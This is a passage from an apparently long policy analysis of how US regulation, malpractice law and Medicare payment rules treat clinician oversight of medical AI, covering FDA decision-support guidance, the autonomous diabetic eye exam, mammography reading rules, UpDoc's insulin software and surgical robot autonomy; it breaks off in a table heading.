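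Whether an override is negligent depends on the standard of care. Courts usually look to what careful doctors customarily do, so ignoring a tool that few of them use is unlikely to be negligent by itself. But custom is not always a defence. In 1974 Washington's supreme court held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts have gone as far since, but a hospital whose doctors ignored cheap software that clearly outperformed them could not be certain that custom would protect it.

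Software with a better overall record than a radiologist can still be wrong about a particular patient. Suppose the software reads 95% of scans correctly and the radiologist 90%, on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 14 scans in every 100, and the software will be right on 9.5 of those and the radiologist on 4.5. (If they tend to misread the same scans, the software's share is higher.) A radiologist who always overrode the software would therefore be wrong in about two-thirds of disagreements, but if she always deferred to it, she would discard her own correct answer in the other third.

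To do better than the software, a radiologist has to know when she is likely to be right to disagree with it. Usually that means having information the software lacks, such as that an old operation explains the shadow on the scan. A court could reasonably ask her for a reason of this kind, and expect a better one for dismissing an alert about a brain bleed than for ordering an extra test. AB 2575 would have allowed such questions because it left the standard of care in place, but the AMA's November policy might not. Read literally, a law that protects physicians who decline an AI recommendation would cover a radiologist who dismissed every alert without reading it.

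The doctor who reviews 200 renewals an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to find such a reason. If the software is more accurate than her snap judgment, her patients are safest when she approves everything, and in that case the company is paying her only for her signature.

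## The FDA's line between informing and replacing a clinician's judgment

The FDA has a test for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. The test distinguishes software whose advice a clinician can check from software whose advice she can only accept or refuse, and it is the most detailed test of human direction in American law. A product that passes is not a medical device, and its maker can sell it without submitting anything to the FDA.

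### Competent human intervention

The idea goes back to a draft policy on computer products that the FDA published in 1987 and restated in 1989. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of product that makers could sell without registering them or notifying the agency first: general-purpose products, software that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, software for teaching and non-clinical research, and software that left an opportunity for "competent human intervention". Makers had to notify the FDA if their software excluded such intervention.

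*Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the agency's explanation of the phrase. A human had to intervene "before any impact on human health occurs", for example by using clinical judgment and experience to check the output. The policy remained a draft, but Watson and colleagues report that the FDA worked from it for almost 20 years.

This standard was easy to meet because it required only a chance to intervene and set no minimum for the time or information the human should have. The telehealth doctor who approves 200 renewals an hour would arguably have met it, since she is competent and no prescription reaches a pharmacy until she clicks.

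### What Congress exempted

In December 2016 Congress took some of this software out of the FDA's hands. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support falls outside the legal definition of a device if its maker:

- does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements for a medical purpose
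- intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines
- intends it to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
- intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient

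To be exempt, the software must meet all four criteria. The criteria on images and medical information depend on the data a product uses and relate only loosely to human direction. A program that measures a nodule on a CT scan is a device however carefully a radiologist checks it, while one that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. The clinician's role matters for the other two criteria, on recommendations and review.

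Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a software function to device regulation, after notice and a comment period, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The exemption does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of devices.

The FDA has changed its interpretation of the criteria several times. In its first draft guidance, it expected users to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own, according to *Genetic database software as medical devices*. It issued final guidance in 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026 and corrected the replacement on 29 January. The corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is current. It sets out the agency's thinking and does not bind companies or courts.

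### Replacing or directing

As the FDA reads the Cures Act, exempt software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a clinician's decision, but its maker must not intend it "to replace or direct" the clinician's judgment. "To replace" describes a purpose in this standard, because the Act's criteria depend throughout on the maker's intent. One draft of California's AB 1979 also used the words "to replace", but left unclear whether they described a purpose or a result.

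The FDA decides whether software directs a clinician mainly by the form of its output. It accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive." In practice, a single recommendation seems little different from the top entry on a ranked list, which may well be the only one a busy doctor reads.

The 2022 guidance applied this rule without exceptions. According to the law firm Covington, software makers seemed to need to offer a list of options for every situation, even if only one was clinically appropriate. A company whose software identified the one right drug apparently had to add worse options or accept device regulation. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes Senator Bill Cassidy's April 2024 complaint that the guidance departed from the Cures Act.

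Under the more lenient 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. The guidance's examples include a program that names a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. They also include a program that sorts people with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon.

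Lawyers disagree about the effect of this guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software that gives a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. Covington thinks the FDA kept its reading of the statute and chose not to enforce it. Covington is right on the text, since the FDA still writes that such software fails the recommendation criterion. The maker's protection is therefore a regulator's promise not to enforce the rules, much like Doctronic's in Utah. The FDA can withdraw its promise by revising the guidance.

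The FDA has not said how a maker should decide whether only one option is "clinically appropriate". Doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for the same infection, so the antibiotic example suggests the agency does not use the phrase very strictly.

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as cutting unnecessary regulation and promoting innovation.

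### Reviewing the basis

The review criterion comes closest to the conditions for real direction, because it concerns what the clinician can find out and whether she has time to use it. The FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- in plain language, how the maker developed and tested it, including the general method, the data, and the results of validation studies, so that a clinician can judge whether they apply to her patients
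- for the patient at hand, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as missing or corrupted data

Makers may use another approach if it lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. The 2026 version of the guidance also tells them to avoid information overload and put the details most important to the decision first.

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program counts as a device, even when the underlying code could be identical. One program ranks cancer drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. Another does the same for depression treatments. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

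A doctor using the cancer program does not have to open any of the reports. Like the signed version of AB 1979, the criterion protects her ability to use her judgment but does not require her to use it.

### Too little time to check

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision is a device no matter how much it discloses, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of its recommendation. Examples include a program that searches records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, and one that recommends an antidote for a patient who may have been poisoned by the heart drug digoxin.

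The FDA supports this rule by pointing to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The FDA says the bias is stronger in urgent decisions because the clinician has less chance to consider other information. It therefore considers both how urgent the decision is and how much of the task the software automates.

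The FDA's evidence for this is thin. Its guidance cites one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The second objection is weak, because being used to deciding quickly is different from being able to check a program's reasoning quickly. But experiments on clinicians now exist, and it is odd that the FDA did not cite any in its 2026 revision.

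In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the recommendation criterion. Critics replied that the statute contains no such limit. The FDA has since moved urgency to the review criterion, which answers them better because lack of time affects whether a clinician can review a recommendation. The move changes few results, since software has to meet all the criteria. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out a leftover reference in the 6 January text, which the FDA deleted on 29 January.

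### Risk over years and risk tonight

Two heart programs in the FDA's guidance illustrate the time rule most clearly. Both use a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. One predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, while the other predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours.

Suppose a doctor uses the long-term program at a routine appointment, and it estimates the patient's ten-year risk at 18%. The inputs are single measurements and facts from the record, not images or signals that would make the program a device. In 2022, the FDA would have counted the specific figure against the program. But the doctor has time to check the inputs, remember that the patient's father died of a heart attack at 50, repeat a blood pressure reading that seems too high, and discuss statins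 at the next visit. If the maker has disclosed what it should, the program meets the review criterion, and the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it.

Suppose the program takes the same inputs and reports, in the same form, an 18% risk of a heart attack by tomorrow. The doctor has to decide at once whether to send the patient to hospital, so the FDA presumes that she cannot review the basis for the estimate first. Because the program fails the review criterion, it does not qualify for the leniency on single outputs. It is a device, and the FDA intends to regulate it as one.

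These two examples leave a large gap between them. The FDA also accepts a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant. As Covington points out, the agency has not said when a decision becomes time-critical, so the maker of a program that predicts risk over the next two weeks has to guess whether it informs such decisions.

The time until a predicted event is also only a rough guide to how much time a doctor has to review the prediction. A doctor who gets the 24-hour warning while the patient is in the room might spend 15 minutes examining him and recording his heart rhythm, while a doctor with a full waiting room might spend five seconds on the ten-year figure.

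### The maker's intent

The FDA accepts this imprecision because it has to classify a product before it knows who will use it, so it looks at what the maker intends. NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Digital Health* (2024) explains that categories depend on intended use, not the underlying algorithm, so different versions of one product may fall into different categories.

What clinicians do has little effect on whether software counts as a device. The surgical ward's alert closely resembles an FDA example in which software checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration. That software is a device, and would still be one if nurses went to the bedside after every alert. The cancer program stays exempt even if doctors never open the study reports behind it.

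The telehealth doctor's 18 seconds don't count either, at least if her employer chose the pace. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the intended user is "expected to have sufficient time and training". A developer could sell renewal software on that assumption to a company that then gives its doctors too little time. The developer would have a weaker claim to the exemption if it had designed the screen for 200 approvals an hour, because the FDA may infer intent from a product's design and marketing as well as its label.

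Judging by intent suits the FDA, which regulates manufacturers and mostly leaves the practice of medicine to the states. But this means the test doesn't show whether a clinician actually reviewed anything. Medical boards and malpractice courts may find out later, usually after a patient has been hurt.

### What follows from failing

Software that fails the test becomes a regulated device, which a company may lawfully sell only after meeting the requirements for its class. Watson and colleagues describe three risk classes. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market or, if it is new, asks the FDA to classify it through the De Novo route. High-risk devices need full premarket approval.

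The FDA therefore allows software to replace a clinician's judgment, but it wants evidence first. Some image-reading software has already gone through this process. Many devices that fail the test because they direct a doctor will then reach the market as prescription devices. They can do so because the prescription rule does not require the doctor to make the decision.

Patients lose a safeguard when software passes the test, because the FDA does not check the accuracy of exempt software. A clinician who uses it relies on the maker's disclosures and any testing her hospital has done.

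The exemption covers only software for health care professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules on some low-risk products. This supports Bressman's view that Doctronic's refill software is a device, at least where it deals with the patient and no clinician reviews the case. The FDA's position also conflicts with the Cicero Institute's model act, under which apps that only advise patients are the least likely to need a licence. The FDA worries more about these apps because patients are less able than doctors to tell when the advice is wrong.

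### Can a language model show its basis?

Critics have long argued that complex software cannot meet a standard of independent review. *The wizard behind the curtain* argued this in 2016 about expert systems, which, unlike a textbook, generally hide how they reach a conclusion. *Genetic database software as medical devices* cites the related worry that inscrutable algorithms are "eroding" the exemption, because reviewers cannot meaningfully second-guess the results. Large language models make the problem worse because they can write a fluent explanation for any answer, and that explanation may not describe how they reached it.

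The objection holds for some products but not others, because "basis" can mean either the process that produced the recommendation or the reasons that justify it. A doctor cannot inspect that process in a language model, but she can often inspect the reasons.

Suppose a model recommends the lower dose of the blood thinner apixaban for a woman with an irregular heartbeat, and cites the drug's label. The label calls for the lower dose when a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a raised creatinine level, which suggests poor kidney function. The patient is 82 and weighs 55 kilograms. The doctor can confirm all this in a minute without needing to know how the model reached its answer. She could have reached the same recommendation on her own, which is what the FDA's first draft required.

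Now suppose a model has learned from thousands of records to predict which antidepressant will work for a patient, and no guideline gives the same answer. The only reason to believe the recommendation is the model's record of being right. The doctor can read a study of that record, but she can't tell whether the model is wrong about this patient. The FDA's guidance gives a similar example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The guidance classifies it as a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the maker tested it on independent data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

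The 2026 guidance makes things a little easier for opaque software. It recommends that makers summarise their "general approach", and according to National Law Review, explaining the software's logic or methods appears to be only one way of doing so. But the FDA still expects recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, and it wants clinicians to be able to see how the logic applied to the patient, which the antidepressant model could not show.

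Even with the apixaban answer, the doctor can check what it cites more easily than what it leaves out. If the patient also takes a drug that interacts with apixaban and the answer omits it, the justification will still look complete.

A bigger difficulty is that the FDA's test assumes a product with a definite purpose and a known list of inputs, and a general chatbot has neither. The same model that answers a routine question about apixaban will also answer one about a digoxin overdose in the emergency department, which is a time-critical use. To keep the model exempt, its maker would have to define which questions it is for and make it refuse the rest. The guidance offers almost no help with this, as it mentions AI only in a list of possible methods.

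On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of independence that runs from non-directive information through advice that directs an action to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The framework also considers how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency acknowledges the boundary between informing and directing may be a continuum. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency also asks whether a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" should lower the risk rating of software that otherwise tells a patient what to do. Such disclaimers should carry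 little weight, because makers can add them easily without changing the advice.

The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it also leaves open when a generative AI product counts as a device, the question many developers most need answered. Formal guidance could take months or years. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Companies that already sell doctors a language model for clinical advice are therefore relying on the exemption or on the FDA's restraint.

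The FDA received hundreds of comments by its October deadline. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the agency to hold developers, who they say are best equipped to evaluate these devices, responsible for their safety and performance. That is a reasonable position on liability, but it is awkward for the exemption, which depends on clinicians being able to evaluate each recommendation themselves. If they can't do that for generative AI, the software belongs under device regulation, where the developer must evaluate it and the FDA can check the work.

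## Diagnostic software, from second reader to unattended result

Software that analyses medical images falls outside the Cures Act exemption, so the FDA usually reviews its accuracy before a company can sell it. The intended use the agency agrees to also sets out what the clinician is supposed to do. For some products, the clinician reads the whole scan before looking at the software's marks. For an eye exam the FDA authorised in 2018, no clinician has to look at the image.

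### Marks, queues and proposed diagnoses

In 1998 the FDA approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The radiologist was supposed to read the films unaided and reach a view before checking the marks and deciding whether anything deserved another look. Radiologists call software used this way a second reader. It fits any reasonable idea of clinician direction, because the radiologist has already done a full reading before the software contributes. That depends on the order, and newer products often show their marks from the start. A radiologist who sees marks when she opens a scan may spend less time on the areas outside them.

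Triage software changes which scan a radiologist opens first. An early product from Viz.AI picks out CT images that may show a stroke, as Muoio notes in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*. Medicare pays hospitals extra for some of these tools, including up to $137.53 a case in fiscal year 2027 for a program that flags potentially urgent findings on body CT scans, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*.

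Under the FDA's definition, triage software may not point to a spot in the image or remove a scan from the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan in the ordinary way. But the software affects how long patients wait. Suppose 24 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the twelfth shows a bleed that the software has missed. The radiologist would have opened that scan after 55 minutes. If the software moves four later scans to the front, she opens it after 75. She reads it correctly, and no clinician chose the extra 20 minutes. The hospital accepted the risk of such delays when it installed the software, so the installation was a form of rule-setting, although few radiologists would think of it as their decision.

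Other software proposes a diagnosis, for example by estimating the likelihood that a breast lump is cancer. A radiologist can check that estimate against the image, but some software detects things no human can see. One type of program estimates from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether the heart is pumping weakly. Cardiologists cannot reliably tell this from the tracing, so they cannot check the program's output directly. A cardiologist can order an ultrasound of the heart, which will settle the question. Until the result comes back, she directs the next step in the patient's care but relies on the software for the diagnosis.

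### The autonomous eye exam

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, and patients may notice nothing until late. Doctors can treat it if they find it in time, but the FDA estimated in 2018 that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. IDx, a company founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, designed its IDx-DR exam for family doctors' offices and diabetes clinics, where these patients already go.

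A staff member photographs each retina twice, and the software sends the pictures to a data centre for analysis. If the pictures are good enough, one of two results comes back. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, either the software has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and the doctor should refer the patient to an eye care professional, or the result is negative and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

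The trial behind the authorisation recruited 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after brief training. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged each patient from a fuller set of images, without seeing the software's results, and the trial measured the software against their verdicts. According to the University of Iowa (2018), the reading centre gave a verdict for 852 participants, and the software gave a result for 819 of them. The software correctly cleared 556 of the 621 patients without the disease, or 90%. It caught about 87% of the 198 patients with the disease and missed 25. Both rates beat the targets the researchers had set in advance.

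The proportions look different in ordinary use, because nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had the disease. In a clinic where one patient in ten has it, 1,000 exams would detect about 87 of the 100 affected patients. The other 13 would be told to come back in a year, which may delay their treatment by that long. About 94 healthy patients would also be referred to an eye doctor, so roughly half of the referrals would lead to an unnecessary appointment.

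### Who directs the exam

In its letter to the company, the FDA classified IDx-DR as a prescription device under § 801.109, which limits such devices to licensed practitioners. It also restricted the exam to one camera model and to adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It warned doctors not to use the device on patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, on people who have had certain eye treatments, or during pregnancy, when retinopathy can progress quickly.

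The doctor who orders the exam therefore makes a small medical decision. She has to know that the patient is eligible, and she should send a patient who mentions floaters straight to a specialist. She also decides what to do with the result, and may refer a patient whose result is negative. Digital Diagnostics, as IDx is now called, says its report includes care instructions, which lets the doctor discuss follow-up before the patient leaves the office.

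She makes no decision about the retina itself. She usually can't read the photograph, and the result doesn't show whether the case was close. She doesn't meet the conditions for real direction, because she can't assess the basis for the result and lacks the skill to judge the case without the software. The FDA knew this when it authorised the exam, since the purpose was to let clinicians outside eye care offer it.

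Defenders can compare the exam to a blood test, where no doctor looks at the blood and nobody thinks the laboratory's analyser is practising medicine. The comparison is sound for the order and the follow-up. It is weaker for the result, because a doctor decides what a glucose reading means for the patient, whereas the eye exam supplies both the conclusion and the next step. But a rapid strep test also gives only a positive or negative, so the difference is partly one of familiarity. A better distinction is that a specialist looking at a retina might also notice a suspicious mole or signs of glaucoma, which IDx-DR does not check for. A patient who hears "negative" may not realise how narrow the test was.

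A clinician directs the patient's care, and the software makes the diagnosis. That may be acceptable, but calling the diagnosis clinician-directed because a doctor ordered the test would mislead the patient. The arrangement may also fall under the ban in California's AB 1979 on AI that performs a licensed function independently. An eye exam that no clinician reads is an obvious candidate for the ban, although a clinic would reply that its doctor ordered the exam and acted on the result.

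*Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught only 30–40% of cases, measured against the strictest reference standard, which grades eyes by their risk of later harm. Abràmoff has an interest in that comparison, and the studies involved different patients from those in the IDx-DR trial. Even so, the figures weaken the case for requiring a human reader, because they cast doubt on the assumption that a specialist looking at each photograph would catch most of the software's misses.

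### The maker's liability

The company has said that it takes responsibility for the software's performance and carries malpractice insurance, as a medical practice would. But a company's public promise does not bind a court, and the National Law Review (2026) considers the question of who is responsible for wrong outputs from autonomous AI "largely unanswered". Hunt and colleagues are therefore too confident in calling it "generally accepted" that liability for an autonomous device falls on its creator.

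The promise is still more than most developers offer, and it divides responsibility sensibly. The doctor is responsible if she screens a patient who has floaters or ignores a positive result. If the software misreads a good photograph of an eligible patient, the company should be responsible, because the doctor could not have prevented the error.

The company's liability for an ordinary miss is less clear. The FDA authorised the exam knowing that it missed about one case in eight, so a court may not consider such a miss a defect. A company that takes responsibility for "performance" could mean that it will compensate every patient whose disease the software misses, or only those harmed because the software did worse than its label stated. The first meaning would be much more valuable to patients but also expensive for the company, which is a reason to want it in a contract.

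### The exam today

Digital Diagnostics now sells the exam as LumineticsCore, and at least two competitors have FDA clearance for similar products. Few patients get these exams. Hunt and colleagues describe autonomous eye exams as among the most thoroughly validated uses of medical AI, but estimate that even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. Unattended diagnosis has remained rare since the FDA's 2018 decision, and nearly all of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices the agency has cleared still leave the interpretation to a clinician.

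Hunt and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on the same task. The best, GPT-4o, scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists. The models date from 2024, several generations ago, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting part of the article is its proposal that state medical boards license such models for a single task, after testing on that task, much as states license physician assistants to help a physician. Hunt and colleagues point out that boards never test doctors this way. A doctor's accuracy at a particular diagnosis is normally examined only in research or after a malpractice complaint.

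### Why a physician must read a mammogram

Mammography, which has a firm rule about human reading, is a partial exception to that last claim. Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992 after finding that the quality of breast X-rays varied widely. The Act calls for a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. Under the FDA's regulations, that physician needs a licence, specialist training and recent practice, including at least 960 examinations over two years. The written report must name the physician. The clinic must also follow up its positive findings, compare them with biopsy results, and analyse the figures for each physician at least once a year.

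A clinic therefore cannot send a woman a result based on images that only software has read, even if the software is more accurate than its radiologists and the FDA has cleared it. The Act itself requires a physician to interpret the images, so the FDA could adjust the details by regulation but could not remove that requirement. Software may mark, sort or score the images, as long as the physician interprets them.

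The rules are strict about who reads mammograms but much less so about how. They set no minimum reading time and do not require the radiologist to examine the images before seeing the software's result. A radiologist who glanced for a second at each mammogram the software marked normal and then signed it off might technically comply. The annual analysis gives some protection, but it reveals false alarms better than missed cancers, which a clinic may never hear about.

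Federal law requires a physician to interpret mammograms but lets software read images from diabetic eye exams without one. The difference is largely historical. Radiologists were already reading mammograms when Congress acted, and some read them badly, whereas many people with diabetes were getting no eye exam at all. Software should have to match a qualified reader if it replaces one, but otherwise it only has to be good enough to be worth having. That reasoning would justify an exception to the mammography rule in places with no radiologist if clinics couldn't already send digital images to a radiologist anywhere in the country.

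### UpDoc: a doctor's plan and a language model

UpDoc's software for people with type 2 diabetes also acts without a clinician checking each result, yet the doctor has more say in what it does. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and described the product as the first medical device software with a large language model that patients talk to. (MedTech Dive's later report that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way is hard to square with this, unless the product was not yet on sale or the reporter was not counting a model that only handles conversation.)

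The patient gives the software information by voice or text chat and receives new medication instructions, which follow a treatment plan that the patient's health care provider has specified. Under the clearance, the software may carry out the plan but not write one.

Suppose a doctor's plan for a patient on long-acting insulin is to add two units every three days while his morning glucose stays above 130, and to cut the dose by four units and alert the clinic if it falls below 70. On Monday the patient reports 142, and the software tells him to take two more units. No clinician sees the exchange before he injects. But the doctor chose the numbers for a patient she knows, and anyone can read them and check whether the software followed them. The plan is a standing order for one person, with a closer connection between doctor and patient than at the flu clinic. The doctor has no such control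 over the eye exam, because she didn't write the criteria for finding retinopathy and can't inspect them.

The doctor does not control the software's conversation with the patient. If the patient says his glucose is 115 and the software records 150, it will raise a dose that should have stayed the same, even though her rule was right. He may also mention that he has been vomiting and ask whether to skip his insulin, which the plan does not cover. Whether the software then stops and sends him to a clinician depends on how UpDoc built it. A doctor who prescribes the software should ask about this before she asks about its dose calculations.

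McGuireWoods expects such products to remain support tools, because state laws on the practice of medicine and requirements for human involvement are obstacles to independent diagnosis and treatment. It advises health care providers to define where the software may carry out a physician's protocol and where a physician must step in. The FDA's choice of route also suggests caution, because it cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an existing product and so presumably considered the software's medical function familiar.

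### How payment rules sort the same software

Payers have had to decide what they are buying when software does the reading, and their categories are sometimes more exact than those in device law. American doctors bill with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a code set owned by the American Medical Association. The same retinal photograph can be billed under one of three codes, depending on who or what reads it. One code is for review by clinical staff elsewhere, another is for interpretation by a remote physician, and 92229 is for automated analysis at the point of care.

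An appendix to the code set sorts AI services into three categories, which the National Law Review sets out:

| Category | What the software produces | Must a clinician interpret it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, in terms such as "suggestive of" | Yes | Estimating the risk of a weak heart from an electrocardiogram |
| Augmentative | A new measurement that points to a particular condition | Sometimes | Estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan |
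| Autonomous | A conclusion, such as a diagnosis or an intervention | No | The eye exam, 92229 |

The categories classify software by how much of the work it does, which is a poor guide to how far a clinician could check it. The electrocardiogram program is assistive because a clinician has to interpret its output, even though she can't see in the tracing what the software found.

The appendix also divides autonomous services into levels. The eye exam is at the first level, where the software reaches a conclusion but nothing happens until a clinician acts. At the third, the software starts managing the patient's care, and a clinician has to act to stop it. UpDoc's dose changes would probably rank above the eye exam because patients can follow them without a clinician doing anything, even though a doctor wrote the plan. A service can therefore rank as highly autonomous for billing even when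 a doctor has directed much of it in advance.

In 2026 the AMA proposed a framework of codes for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses", which would let hospitals bill for software that interprets scans, laboratory results or heart recordings without a physician performing the analysis. This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's June policy on direction by the treating physician, unless ordering the analysis and acting on it count as direction, as with the eye exam. The policy's wording suggests much more direction than that.

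Nurses' groups object for a different reason. Hospitals include nursing in the room charge, although nurses account for about 30% of hospital labour spending. One analysis of a large academic hospital's prices found 158,475 billable items and no charge for inpatient nursing. Rebecca Love, who founded the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement, warned that money will go to whatever has its own line on the bill. The objection concerns human direction as well as pay. When software on a surgical ward raises an alert, the nurse who goes to the bedside directs the patient's care, but under such codes a hospital could bill for the alert and not for the nurse's visit.

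The National Law Review also warns that a code's "autonomous" label does not exempt a hospital from laws that require human oversight. Having a code does not mean the software has the FDA's permission to be sold, or vice versa.

In July 2026, CMS proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service" in its Medicare rules for hospital outpatient care and physicians' fees, according to WSGR's *CMS Proposes Payment Frameworks for "Software as a Medical Service"* (2026). The agency had previously used "Software as a Service", the computer industry's term for software that customers rent. Reed Smith's *CMS Proposes an Interim Payment Policy for Software as a Medical Service* describes the category as covering software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. As described, the category includes such software whether or not a clinician reads its output.

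Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a policy blog, reports that the outpatient proposal listed 36 billing codes. CMS would move 21 codes that it already paid for separately into its new-technology payment groups, at close to their 2026 rates. The blog called this a "holding pen" because CMS had not worked out how to value the software in the long run.

CMS released the final outpatient rule on 4 November, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Medicare now recognises software as a medical service for payment purposes, according to *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). For example, Vektor Medical makes software that locates the source of an irregular heartbeat from an electrocardiogram. Medicare could previously fold the software's cost into the payment for the heart procedure, but from January it will pay for the software separately.

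Separate payment could weaken human direction or support it. Medicare's fees have long reflected a doctor's time, and Bettelheim and Owens point out that AI could leave the programme paying for labour that nobody performs. If CMS cuts the fee for reading a scan because software has done most of the work, it will also pay for less of the time a careful check takes. It could avoid this by paying for the software and the check separately, and withholding payment for the check when nobody has done it.

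CMS has since indicated that it prefers more autonomy. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* describes a non-binding plan of 13 November 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). CMS would begin with low-risk uses and judge the software by whether it is "better than today". For the eye exam, that would mean better than a system in which half the patients go unexamined. CMS would also work with the FDA on a "competency-based" review of AI devices. According to the National Law Review, authorisation under that approach might override state requirements that differ from the FDA's, possibly including those in AB 1979.

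## Surgical robots and the surgeon's control

The autonomous eye exam only produces a result, and a doctor decides what happens next. A surgical robot acts on the patient's body, sometimes irreversibly. Who directs an operation therefore depends on who chose each movement of the instruments and whether a surgeon had time to prevent a bad one.

### Teleoperation

In almost all robotic surgery today, the surgeon chooses every movement. She sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body. Mechanical arms at the bedside copy her movements of the hand controls, using small instruments inserted through narrow incisions. Engineers call this teleoperation. The software can scale her movements down and filter out a tremor, but the instruments don't move unless she moves her hands.

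The FDA says in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a web page for patients and doctors, that such a device is not a robot because it "cannot perform surgery without direct human control". The agency used the same sentence when it cleared Senhance, a competitor to the dominant da Vinci system.

If the surgeon directs every movement, the FDA can evaluate the robot as a complex instrument and leave her conduct to hospitals, medical boards and courts. The agency expects manufacturers to run adequate training programmes, but it doesn't supervise or accredit surgeons' training.

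Some surgical robots have never fitted the description "direct human control." In November 1992, a robot called Robodoc drilled a hole in a man's thigh bone in Sacramento to hold a hip implant. By the following February, it had done the same for nine more patients under an FDA exemption for experimental devices. A later machine of the same kind, TSolution One, designs a plan to fit the patient's anatomy and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool. The surgeon is in charge of the operation, but "direct human control" overstates her role during the milling.

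### From no autonomy to full autonomy

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* sets out a six-level scale of surgical autonomy adapted from one for self-driving vehicles. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a version that starts at level 1. They screened 37,981 records from the FDA's databases and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023.

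| Level | Name | What the machine does | Robots found by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
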